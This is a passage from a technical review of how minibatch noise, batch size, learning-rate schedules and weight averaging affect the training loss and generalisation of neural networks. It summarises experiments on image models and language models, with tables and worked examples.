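The left-hand side measures how far training gets along the path of gradient descent with very small steps. When the number of epochs is fixed, a higher η/b therefore means both more noise and more progress along this path. Selecting only networks with full training accuracy does not remove the difference in progress, because cross-entropy keeps falling after every example is classified correctly.

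Jastrzębski and colleagues trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tuned the learning rate for each training schedule. Alternating between a low learning rate and one five times higher gave 90.2 per cent test accuracy, and so did alternating between a large batch and one a fifth of the size. A constant schedule gave 88.2 per cent. The learning rate and batch size were thus interchangeable, as expected if their ratio is what matters. The ratio stops predicting the outcome once the steps become too large for the small-step theory.

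### Equal numbers of steps

Smith and colleagues tested whether large batches merely need more steps by training a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at every batch size. They searched for the best learning rate at each size, training 15 networks per learning rate and averaging the best 12. They kept momentum, weight decay, data augmentation and the group size for batch normalisation the same. The learning rates below are effective rates, η/(1 − μ).

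| Batch size | Epochs | Best learning rate | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 0.232 | 93.5 |
| 512 | 100 | 4 | 0.171 | 94.2 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 8 | 0.107 | 94.5 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 0.058 | 94.9 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 16 | 0.025 | 94.7 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.017 | 94.6 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.019 | 92.5 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 0.039 | 89.9 |

When the batch size increased from 2,048 to 16,384, test accuracy fell by 2.4 points, even though training loss fell by two thirds. Shorter runs at the larger batch size did no better, so training for too long does not explain the drop. Smith and colleagues found similar declines for other Wide-ResNets, an autoencoder and a recurrent language model.

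However, the best batch size was 2,048, and accuracy was 1.4 points lower with batches of 256. The runs with batches of 256 had trained for only 50 epochs and had the highest training loss, so they were probably undertrained. When every batch size was trained for 200 epochs, accuracy was the same for all batch sizes up to about 512. The experiment shows that very large batches reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy keeps improving as batches get smaller.

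One row also fits poorly with an explanation based on η/b alone. At batch size 8,192, the best learning rate was 4, so the noise scale was a quarter of that at 16,384, yet accuracy was 2.1 points higher. Unless that entry is a misprint, something other than the noise scale contributed to the drop in accuracy.

Smith and colleagues also fixed the batch size at 64 and increased training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that minimised the training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that maximised test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. They take this as evidence for an optimal noise scale. Because the batch size was fixed, the result could equally be evidence for an optimal learning rate. A high learning rate can keep weights out of sharp minima even without noise.

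### Full-batch training with explicit regularisation

Minibatch noise does not appear to be essential for low test error, since full-batch training can perform comparably to SGD when tuned. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step. It reached 95.68 per cent validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Both methods used random data augmentation, so the full-batch gradient still varied randomly from step to step. When they removed that randomness too, full-batch training still reached over 95 per cent.

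Full-batch training matched the final accuracy of small-batch training but used more compute. It needed more steps, strict limits on the length of the gradient and explicit regularisation. With standard settings, it fitted the training data poorly and generalised poorly, which suggests that part of the usual gap in test error between full-batch and small-batch training is an optimisation problem.

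The regularisation builds on a penalty equal to η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient, which Xu and colleagues also use in their analysis of sharpness. A full-batch method can include this penalty by computing the gradients of all the small batches and averaging their squared lengths. This steers training towards minima where small batches would have produced little noise.

This result is compatible with that of Smith and colleagues. Noise improved a standard recipe, and a deterministic recipe designed to have a similar effect did about as well. Good generalisation on CIFAR-10 therefore does not require random sampling, although the bias it introduces may still be useful.

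### When noise helps and when it hurts

The benefit also depends on the network's initialization and the amount of training data. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) varied both in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*. They multiplied the network's output by a factor α. A large α puts the network in the lazy regime, and a small α makes it learn features.

The tasks were to tell even from odd MNIST digits and animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. Training used the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example whose correct class outscores the other by at least a set margin. Each run continued until the total loss was zero, so no run stopped too early. The main comparison varied the learning rate η at a fixed batch size b, within a range where only the ratio η/b mattered.

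With 1,024 training examples, test error was lowest at small α and at a noise scale proportional to the highest noise scale at which training converged. In the lazy regime, more noise first slightly raised and then lowered the test error of a fully connected network on MNIST, but it raised the error of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With more training data, the convolutional network's error also began to fall at high noise.

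In the lazy regime, the noise scale at which test error began to improve was roughly proportional to the training-set size to the power −0.5, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. Sclocchi and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier trained on data whose labels depend only on the sign of the first input coordinate, x₁. SGD noise enlarges the weights on the other coordinates in proportion to η/b, and these weights disturb every prediction. For the classifier to get an example with a small x₁ right, the weight on x₁ must grow until it outweighs the disturbance. A larger training set contains examples with smaller x₁, so this weight must grow further.

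In the linear classifier, doubling a strong noise doubles both kinds of weight, so the decision boundary stays the same and the classifier gets no better. In a neural network, larger weight changes can also end the lazy regime, which may raise or lower test error. Sclocchi and colleagues leave open what determines whether the error rises or falls. Flatness cannot explain the difference, because all their solutions have zero hinge loss and lie in flat regions.

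Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, varied both learning rate and batch size and found three regimes. They again trained at a constant learning rate until the hinge loss was zero. With small batches and high learning rates, test error depended only on η/b. With low learning rates, training behaved like gradient descent and neither setting mattered. With large batches and high learning rates, the first few steps largely determined the size of the final weights, and η/b no longer predicted test error.

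Across the plane, test error ranged from about 2 to 4 per cent for a fully connected network on 32,768 MNIST images, and from about 10 to 17 per cent for a convolutional network on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The batch size at which η/b stopped predicting the result grew with the training set. For the MNIST network, it grew as the 0.2 power of the number of training images, so 16 times as much data multiplied it by about 1.7.

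Small batches did not always give the lowest test error; in the linear classifier, full-batch training at a high learning rate was best. In the convolutional network, a large margin takes training out of the lazy regime. Early stopping then removed most of the effect of both the learning rate η and the batch size b, so noise seems to have worked much like early stopping in that case.

### Sharp copies of the same function

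The flat-minima hypothesis has a more basic problem than its uneven correlations. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, point out that sharpness depends on how a network's weights represent its function. For example, ReLU units have a rescaling symmetry, so multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 in a unit with output u · max(0, vx) can change the sharpness without changing the outputs or the test error.

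With one training example, x = 1 with label 1, the minima form the same valley uv = 1 as before. Every point in this valley makes the same predictions, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Increasing u further while keeping uv = 1 makes the trace arbitrarily large. Changing the coordinates used for the weights can also change sharpness without changing any prediction.

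SGD still behaves differently at the two copies because it takes its steps in the given coordinates. Suppose fresh label noise with variance σ² keeps the weights moving. With η = 0.001, b = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the small-step formula (ησ²/2b)Tr(H) gives a prediction variance at x = 1 of 0.00004 at (1, 1) and 0.002 at (10, 0.1). The same noise scale therefore produces 50 times as much variance at the sharp copy. Jastrzębski and colleagues derive a similar formula, (η/4b)Tr(H), for the average training loss. They assume that the minimum has zero loss and that the gradient covariance equals the Hessian. These assumptions conflict for squared loss with fixed labels, because the noise then vanishes at zero loss.

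Both copies compute the same function at w\* and have the same bias, so the difference in their error disappears when the noise stops. That difference therefore cannot explain why one fully trained network generalises better than another. Jastrzębski and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues that SGD tends not to find the sharp copies. This is plausible because persistent noise moves u and v towards equal size, but that movement makes the minimum flatter without changing any predictions. Some of the flatness that experiments attribute to small batches could therefore be irrelevant to test error.

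One remedy is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling does not change. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested several such measures on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large image dataset, and on fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image-text model, and BERT, a language model. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, and higher learning rates went with lower test error in some set-ups and higher test error in others. In several cases, sharper minima had lower error on data from a different distribution than the training data.

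### Training that sees each example once

All the experiments so far train on the same examples more than once, which lets a network fit individual examples. In single-pass training, every batch contains new examples, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected test loss. Increasing the batch size at a fixed learning rate and number of steps then only reduces the noise in that estimate.

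In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps in both kinds of training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, which contains 5 million synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2-small on web text from the C4 dataset. They also trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet, using ten epochs with data augmentation to approximate a single pass.

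When the networks were trained repeatedly on a limited dataset, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. In single-pass training, large batches were better throughout, so any benefit from the noise did not outweigh its harm.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether large batches lead to different and better solutions by switching from small batches to large ones partway through training. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a network trained with large batches from the start, although for GPT-2-small the curves matched only after a shift in time. The networks' predictions also became similar. This suggests that noise mostly slows progress along a common path and adds fluctuation around it. For a quadratic loss with noise that does not depend on the weights, they prove that SGD's weights, averaged over the noise,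 equal those of gradient descent at every step.

Although large batches did better, Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay can still improve single-pass training, so regularisation can help even when data are fresh. The large-batch result concerns minibatch noise at the batch sizes and learning rates they tested.

### Equal steps and equal data

Small batches look much better if the comparison fixes the amount of data instead of the number of steps. A quadratic approximation shows why. Let g be the full gradient and S₁ the noise covariance for a batch of one. A single SGD step lowers the expected loss by about

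η‖g‖² − ½η² ( gᵀHg + Tr(HS₁)/b ).

Choosing the best η gives a decrease of

maximum decrease / (1 + b_c/b), where b_c = Tr(HS₁)/(gᵀHg).

The maximum is the decrease in loss without noise. If b_c stays constant, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1 + b_c/b, and the number of examples is proportional to b + b_c. A batch of b_c/10 needs 11 times the minimum number of steps but only 1.1 times the minimum number of examples, while a batch of 10b_c needs 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum examples. Larger batches therefore reach a lower loss in the same number of steps, and smaller batches reach a lower loss with the same number of examples, but the calculation does not cover generalisation.

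In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 30 million active parameters on a fixed 600 million tokens (pieces of text). They varied the batch size from 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, so the number of steps fell from about 1.2 million to 286. They tuned the learning rate and each optimiser's averaging times at every batch size. All four optimisers tested, including Adam and plain SGD, reached their lowest validation loss with the smallest batches.

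Earlier studies had found that very small batches work badly with Adam. Marek and colleagues trace this to the setting β₂, which determines over how many steps Adam averages squared gradients. They recommend keeping the average constant in tokens instead, by changing β₂ to

β₂^(new batch size/old batch size).

If Adam's β2 is set so that its averaging window covers the same number of tokens at every batch size, it rises from 0.95 at a batch size of 512 to 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. When an earlier experiment was repeated with this rule, batsizes of 16 and 32 went from performing worse than batch sizes of 128 and 256 to performing about equally well.

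The advantage of small batches was less clear in larger models. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and tuned learning rates, Adam with a batch of 1 only matched a batch of 512. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a batch of 1 did better than the large-batch baseline, but that baseline used published default settings because tuning would have taken too much compute. Small batches were much less sensitive to poorly chosen settings, so untuned comparisons tend to favour them.

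Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) separate the effects of batch size and step count on SGD with momentum in *Is your batch size the problem?* They trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. SGD came close to Adam with batches of 64 sequences but was far behind with batches of 1,024, which allowed only a sixteenth as many steps. In a second experiment with fixed numbers of steps, the gap narrowed as training went on and SGD could eventually match or beat Adam, so large batches had slowed SGD rather than leaving it permanently stuck in worse solutions.

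In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16, SGD beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Srećković and colleagues kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 throughout, a value that Marek and colleagues found too low for small batches, so part of SGD's lead may be due to that setting.

### Increasing the batch size during training

b_c is small when the gradient is large compared with its noise, which is typical of early training, so a fixed large batch would waste data at the start. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on the language models OLMo 1B and 7B in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They trained copies of each of several checkpoints on 2 billion more tokens with different batch sizes, and recorded the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. This critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around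 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens each.

A simplified b_c that leaves out the Hessian underestimated the measured values by several orders of magnitude. The simplification assumes SGD and equal curvature in all directions, and neither assumption holds for OLMo.

Merrill and colleagues then trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens with three batch-size schedules. One kept the batch at 1,024 sequences, and another kept it at 4,096. The third, the warm-up schedule, started at 1,024 and doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They multiplied the learning rate by √2 at each doubling. Training then continued for another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero.

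| Schedule | Training loss before the final stage | Training loss after it | Loss on test questions after it | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1,024 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 | 0 per cent |
| Warm-up from 1,024 to 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 | 43 per cent |
| Batch of 4,096 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 | 75 per cent |

The losses on test questions are in bits per byte of the correct answers, averaged over several question-answering datasets.

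Batch-size warm-up gave a loss 0.0166 lower than the constant small batch before the final stage of training, and 0.0053 lower after it. About two thirds of the lead disappeared in that stage, as the learning rate fell to zero, so much of it probably came from weaker fluctuation late in training. The remaining difference is about half the tolerance of 0.01 that Merrill and colleagues allowed when measuring critical batch sizes. They also don't report how much the loss varies between random seeds, so the gain in efficiency is much clearer than the gain in loss.

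The small batch did best of the three schedules on the test questions, beating warm-up by 0.0204 bits per byte before the final stage and by 0.0077 after it. On held-out text after the final stage, warm-up was ahead by 0.0025 on C4, while the small batch was ahead by 0.0050 on the Pile, another large text collection. Repeating the three schedules with several seeds would show whether the small batch's lead on the questions is more than chance.

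## How much error does late fluctuation add, and what removes it?

Late fluctuation probably accounted for much of batch growth's lead in the OLMo experiment. When gradient noise persists and the learning rate η stays constant, the loss stops falling at the noise floor, a level set by this fluctuation.

Consider one weight with curvature a = 1, learning rate η = 0.1 and noise variance S = 1 for a batch of one example. It starts at a distance of 10 from the minimum, where the loss is 50. Without noise, each step would remove a tenth of the distance and the loss would fall towards zero. With noise, the stationary variance C is 0.053, so the average loss levels off at

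½aC = ηS / (2(2 − ηa)) = 0.026.

After about 36 steps, the fluctuation adds as much to the loss as what remains of the starting distance, and longer training soon stops helping. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same floor on the loss and uses the result to compare ways of lowering it.

### Smaller steps, larger batches or an average

Three remedies can each cut the variance of this weight about tenfold. For the first two, the table shows how many steps the variance takes to come within 10 per cent of its new level.

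| Remedy | New variance | Steps | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower η from 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.0050 | 227 | 227 |
| Raise b from 1 to 10 | 0.0053 | 22 | 220 |
| Average the last 180 weights | 0.0053 | 180 | 180 |

A lower learning rate, a larger batch and weight averaging all need about 200 examples because each averages the noise over roughly that many. A lower learning rate also slows whatever the model still has to learn. A larger batch needs fewer steps, which saves time if the hardware can process the examples in parallel. Weight averaging changes the model taken from the weights without affecting training.

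Averaging works because the weight is sometimes on one side of the minimum and sometimes on the other. The average of k successive weights has a variance of about S/(a²k) once k is much larger than 1/(ηa), the number of steps for which a fluctuation lasts. Most practitioners use an exponential moving average (EMA), which at each step keeps a fraction τ of its old value and adds a fraction 1 − τ of the current weights. Hu and colleagues show that this multiplies the stationary variance by

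(1 − τ)(1 + τρ) / ((1 + τ)(1 − τρ)), with ρ = 1 − ηa.

With τ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.09 for a curvature of 1 but 0.91 for a curvature of 0.01. An EMA that removes most of the fluctuation in steep directions can therefore leave nearly all of it in flat ones. This usually has little effect on the loss, because flat directions have weaker noise and contribute less to the floor.

### What averaging leaves behind

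Averaging brings the weights to the minimum of the training loss, which wrong labels have shifted. In the two-weight regression with one wrong label, the long-run average is (1.05, 2), not the true (1, 1). On test inputs like the training inputs, the fluctuation adds about 0.005 to the expected squared error and the label shift adds 0.02. Perfect averaging removes only the fluctuation's part, so the added error falls from 0.025 to 0.02. Lowering η or raising b can't bring it below 0.02 either.

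When training uses each example only once, label errors are part of the gradient noise, but averaging cannot remove them completely. In linear regression with b = 1, S is about σ²a near the minimum, so averaging over n steps leaves a variance of about σ²/(an). This is also the variance of the label shift when least squares fits the same n examples, so averaged SGD can match least squares.

If the loss is not quadratic, the average can also miss the minimum. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the loss curves less on one side, so the weight moves farther on that side and shifts the average that way. One version of their loss is x²/2 + 0.5(sin x − x), where x is the weight. With η = 0.1 and S = 1, the average is off by about 0.013, which raises the loss by about 0.0001. The floor that averaging removes is about 300 times larger than this increase, so the bias matters only for large steps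 or strongly asymmetric losses.

A more practical drawback of averaging is lag, because if the model is still improving, the average includes older and worse weights. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, measured this on small language models whose learning rate fell to 5 per cent of its peak. They mixed the final weights with the average of the last few saved checkpoints. A mixture with 40 per cent of the average lowered validation loss by 0.0008 bits per byte, but using the average alone raised it by 0.0007. The learning-rate decay had already removed much of the noise, so full averaging added more error through lag than it removed by reducing fluctuation.

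### Averaging against learning-rate decay in language models

The usual remedy in language-model training is learning-rate decay. Cosine decay lowers the rate along half a cosine curve, which requires choosing the length of the run in advance. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a constant learning rate with an EMA of the weights can match cosine decay without a preset run length. They trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters on web text, using each example once. The EMA had a half-life of 4 per cent of the steps so far.

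One study compared a single constant-rate run with separate cosine runs, each tuned for its own length. The lengths were multiples of a base length of about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. For the 150-million-parameter model, the study chose the constant-rate settings at 4 times the base length and kept them up to 32 times. The constant-rate run's validation loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the tuned cosine run. For the 300-million-parameter model, the constant-rate run beat the cosine runs at every length tested from 4 to 16 times the base length.

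The comparison covers two fairly small models, trained with AdamW (a version of Adam) and no weight decay. The cosine runs used their final weights without averaging, so the result shows that averaging can replace learning-rate decay but doesn't show whether it beats the two combined. With batches of 4,096 sequences, far above the efficient size, a constant learning rate with averaging generally beat cosine at all but the shortest training lengths. This fits the theory, because learning-rate decay mainly slows learning when there is little noise to remove.

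Averaging can recover much more when training has had no learning rate decay. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports on a language model with 3 billion parameters that generates text by gradually transforming noise and was trained entirely without decay. An EMA reconstructed from saved checkpoints lowered held-out cross-entropy by 0.038, from 1.006 for the final weights to 0.968. This comparison doesn't show how well decay would have done.

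Averaging also raises the best learning rate. Averaging the weights before and after a single step is the same as taking half the step, so the best step becomes twice as long. Ousherovitch and Wang found the same tendency in full training runs, where ending at 15 per cent of the peak learning rate instead of 5 per cent raised the validation loss of the final weights by 0.0038 bits per byte but lowered the loss of the partly averaged model. Testing averaging on a schedule tuned for the final weights therefore underestimates its benefit.

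### Why a moving average was not enough for a diffusion model

Large diffusion models usually train at a constant learning rate and generate images from an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. Hu and colleagues tested this recipe on an image model with 675 million parameters and measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Removing the EMA worsened FID by 1.8 to 4.4 points, so late fluctuation was harming image quality.

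They then lowered the learning rate a hundredfold over 40,000 steps, starting from five different points in training. With the EMA kept, decay improved FID at four of the five points and slightly worsened it at the other. For the branch that ended at 400,000 steps, the results were:

| Method | FID at 400,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Constant rate with EMA | 9.21 |
| Decay without EMA | 9.49 |
| Decay with EMA | 9.12 |
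| Schedule-Free | 9.05 |

Schedule-Free is an optimiser that keeps a constant base learning rate, averages the weights over a growing part of the run, and computes gradients at a point between the average and the current weights. It also reached a lower FID than the constant rate with EMA in a longer run of 800,000 steps, 1.87 against 2.08, with FID measured on more images than before.

Decay with EMA gave the steadiest weights but not the best images. Over the next 5,000 steps its loss rose slightly, while the loss of the other two averaged models kept falling. This suggests decay had stopped useful learning as well as fluctuation. The bias that averaging introduces when the loss is not quadratic could also contribute, but the experiment does not isolate it. Schedule-Free's advantage may come partly from faster learning, because it used four times the base learning rate of the standard recipe,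 a rate at which ordinary AdamW became unstable. The FID differences at 400,000 steps are small, and the repeated measurements resampled the images without repeating the training run.

### Growing the batch during training

Raising the batch size b reduces noise without shortening the steps. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, predict that raising the batch size and lowering the learning rate η should have similar effects because both reduce η/b. The two methods gave similar validation-loss curves in their language-model experiments.

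Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, increased the batch size as the weights moved away from their starting point. They reasoned that gradient noise grows with this distance, and measurements at randomly displaced weights supported this. They trained three OLMo2 models, using the same number of tokens for each schedule. The table gives mean validation losses over three seeds.

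| Parameters | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch | Steps, relative to small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 | 8.8 per cent |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 | 8.1 per cent |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 | 5.3 per cent |

The growing batch beat the better fixed size by 0.023 to 0.037, more than the variation between seeds. The smallest model's batch started at 32 and averaged about 365 over all steps, so it must have been large for most of the run, not only near the end. Every run also used cosine decay, so the gain is what batch growth adds to decay.

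Increasing the batch size can also raise the loss, because the same data then provides fewer steps. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a language model with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions. Partway through training, they increased the batch size 16-fold and the learning rate 4-fold. After another 134 million tokens, the loss was higher than in a run that kept the small batch.

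They then kept small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35 and 59.5 per cent of the loss gap, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3 per cent. Dang and colleagues explain this by how the best learning rate depends on the gradient's strength relative to its noise. Where the gradient is relatively strong, a run with one-sixteenth as many steps needs steps about 16 times as long to make the same progress, so a factor of 4 is too small. On this account, most of the loss gap comes from missed progress rather than fluctuation.

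The effect disappeared in branches started near the end of training, when the learning rate was already decaying. The experiment is therefore evidence against increasing the batch size early while using one learning-rate rule for every direction. It provides little evidence about increasing the batch size in the final phase.

### Noise that fades near the minimum

The noise floor exists only if some noise remains at the minimum. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, separate additive noise, which has the same strength everywhere, from multiplicative noise, whose standard deviation is proportional to the gradient. For one weight with purely multiplicative noise, an SGD step multiplies the average squared displacement by

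(1 − ηa)² + η²m²a²,

where m is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the gradient. With a = 1, η = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the factor is 0.81. After 100 steps, the squared displacement is about a billionth of its starting value. There is no floor, and a final reduction in the learning rate (a cooldown) only slows convergence.

Sign-based updates move each weight by exactly η, up or down, depending on the sign of its gradient. With m = 0.5 and Gaussian noise, a step goes in the right direction 97.7 per cent of the time, however close the weight is to the minimum. But a weight within η/2 of the minimum always ends up more than η/2 away, because even a step in the right direction overshoots. The average squared displacement settles at about 0.38η², so halving η cuts this floor to a quarter. Sign-based updates therefore need a cooldown even when plain SGD does not. If there is any additive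 noise, both methods have a floor and benefit from a cooldown.

Interpolating models are close to the multiplicative case because their minibatch noise vanishes at the minimum, so plain SGD leaves no fluctuation for decay or averaging to remove. The shift caused by label noise remains in full. In the regression with 100 examples and 500 weights, it adds 0.251σ² to the expected squared error under any schedule that converges to the same solution. Language models that see each text once still have some noise at the best weights, because the next word is rarely certain.

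Singh and colleagues also trained a small network on 1,500 images of digits. The noise variance fell more than a hundredfold during training, though more slowly than the squared gradient. Plain SGD did best without a cooldown, and its training loss was 2.4 times higher when the cooldown took up 95 per cent of the run. With sign-based updates, a cooldown lowered the training loss from 0.077 to 0.066. Adam's loss reached a floor in their simulations on a quadratic loss, but Adam behaved like SGD on the digits because the gradients shrank faster than its running average of their past size, which made its steps shrink too.

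### High noise early, low noise late

Removing noise is a mistake while it is still moving the weights to a better minimum. In the valley uv = 1 with η = 0.1 and fresh label noise of standard deviation 0.2, the drift from (2, 0.5) towards (1, 1) takes thousands of steps. At (1, 1), fluctuation across the valley adds about 0.004 to the squared error at the training input. If the noise then stops, this error almost vanishes within 20 steps, while the weights stay near (1, 1) because the loss is flat along the valley. Training with high noise early and low noise late can therefore reach the better minimum and then remove most of the fluctuation error.

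Language-model training often follows this pattern, with a constant learning rate for most of the run and a decay at the end. The success of this schedule is weak evidence that early noise selects better minima, because *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same schedule for a model with fixed features, which has only one minimum. In this model, the error from what the model has not yet learned falls as the sum of all learning rates so far grows. Each step also adds noise in proportion to η², and this noise fades as later steps add to the sum.

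For hard targets, it is best to keep the learning rate at its highest stable value for most of the run, then decay it over just enough steps to remove the noise. In one case covered by the theory, input variances fall as the inverse square of their rank, and the noise-free error falls as the −0.2 power of the summed learning rates. The decay then takes about a tenth of a 100,000-step run, ignoring constant factors. For easy targets, it is best to decay the learning rate from the start of the run.

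Fluctuation can hide the progress made at a high learning rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs with and without weight decay. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which makes each step larger relative to them. Its benefit appeared only as the learning rate fell. When the learning-rate decay phase was extended to 30 per cent of training, the loss of the run with weight decay fell below that of the other run by the end. Comparing two schedules before their final learning-rate decay can therefore give the wrong ranking.

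Some evidence suggests that noise also affects which region the weights reach. Zhou and colleagues found that small batches led language models to wider basins. They argue that larger batches then lead deeper into a basin, and recommend starting with small batches and increasing their size late in training. But lowering the noise may undo some of the flatness. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that the predictions of five language models became more sensitive to random changes in the weights as the learning rate decayed. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) found that, on a model with 125 million parameters, weight averaging led to lower curvature than learning rate decay and a similar validation loss. Averaging may thus preserve flatness better, although flatness alone is a poor predictor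 of test error.

The batch-switching experiment of Vyas and colleagues suggests that selection matters little in single-pass training. The case for selection is stronger when a model sees the same examples many times, but most recent experiments on late noise do not test that setting.

When training repeats examples, removing fluctuation can also reduce training loss and test loss by different amounts. It lowers the expected training loss by ½Tr(HC) and the test loss by about ½Tr(G_test C). In the two-weight regression, both gains are about 0.0025 if the test inputs resemble the training inputs, but the test gain doubles if v ranges over ±2. In single-pass training the two gains nearly coincide, and the language-model results above are for held-out text. The gains can diverge widely, as in the digits experiment, where the schedule changed SGD's training loss by a factor of 2.4 while test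 accuracy stayed between 98 and 99 per cent for all the schedules and optimisers.

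## Can displacement measured on training data predict test loss?

Training data can often show how far label errors would move a model's test predictions, but they are a less reliable guide to test loss. Lower prediction variance has correlated with lower test loss mainly among networks that share an architecture and fit their training data closely. Most of the evidence comes from Arpit, who measures the variance without labels, using refitting noise.

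### Measuring the response to label errors

In Arpit's refits, the noise added to the model's outputs usually has a standard deviation of a tenth of their average absolute size. Each refit trains a new copy of the model from w\* under squared loss. After R refits on n training inputs, the estimated variance is

(1/Rn) Σ ‖f_r(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ; w\*)‖², summed over copies r and inputs i,

where f_r is the r-th copy. For a classifier, the outputs are logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Averaging over test inputs instead gives the test-set variance, again without labels.

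The formula for the label shift would give the variance directly, but it requires inverting JJᵀ. Arpit tried this for MobileNetV2 with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only matrix-vector products, but runs of several hundred iterations ended far from the solution. The number of iterations needed can grow with the square root of the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues, so each tenfold reduction in the solver's error could take thousands of iterations for MobileNetV2. Building the matrix explicitly would have taken thousands of Jacobian products for each output.

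Refitting isolates label noise only if nothing else moves the outputs. Without added noise, w\* fits its own outputs exactly, so the gradient is zero and the copies should not move. Batch normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches units off, change a network's outputs during ordinary training. The refits must run in evaluation mode, which freezes the normalisation and turns dropout off. Every copy must also see the batches in the same order, or differences in sampling will add to the variance. The squared loss must fall during the refit, because otherwise the movement is not a response to the new targets. Arpit found it very hard to make the loss fall on ImageNet.

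Brief refitting also misses part of the label shift. In the two-weight regression, refitting with 20 full-batch steps at η = 0.1 moves w₁ almost all the way to its new value, but w₂ only 2 per cent of the way. If v ranges over ±2 in the test data, the full label shift has a prediction variance of about 100σ², whereas the brief refit would give 0.29σ². The weights move most slowly in the directions that the training data constrain least, so a brief refit can miss the directions in which they are most sensitive to label noise.

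The optimiser matters too. For ImageNet, Arpit refitted with AdamW for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, which is 785 steps with 10,000 images and batches of 64. An AdamW step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, whatever the size of the gradient, so no weight could move much more than 0.000008 in total. Halving the added noise would hardly change this movement, although it should divide the variance by four. These estimates probably measure how strongly the outputs respond to small weight changes in general, as sharpness does, more than the label shift.

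For SGD noise, Arpit restarted training at w\* and saved snapshots of the weights. In the synthetic experiments, Arpit ran SGD with momentum for 1,000 steps and compared the outputs with those at w\* every 20 steps after the first 200. At the higher learning rate, directions with curvature below about 0.1 take longer than the run to settle, so the estimate omits part of their stationary fluctuation. On CIFAR-10, Arpit trained with cross-entropy for 10 epochs and saved one snapshot per epoch. Weights can keep drifting under cross-entropy, which would add to the measured variance.

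### Why the training set might be enough

Estimating the variance on training inputs is useful only if test inputs would give a similar value. Arpit proves that the two agree in very wide networks when C is a multiple of the identity, meaning that displacement is equally large in all weights and uncorrelated between them. If p is the number of weights and k bounds the change in the tangent kernel during training, the difference between the two variances is at most

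Tr(C) · [ k(n_train + n_test)/p + a term that vanishes as both datasets grow ].

When C is σ²I, the variance on either dataset is σ² times the average squared length of its Jacobian rows. At initialisation the weights do not depend on the data, so by the law of large numbers both averages approach the same value. Training makes the weights depend on the training set, which could make the two averages differ. But in a very wide network the kernel hardly changes, so both averages stay close to their initial values.

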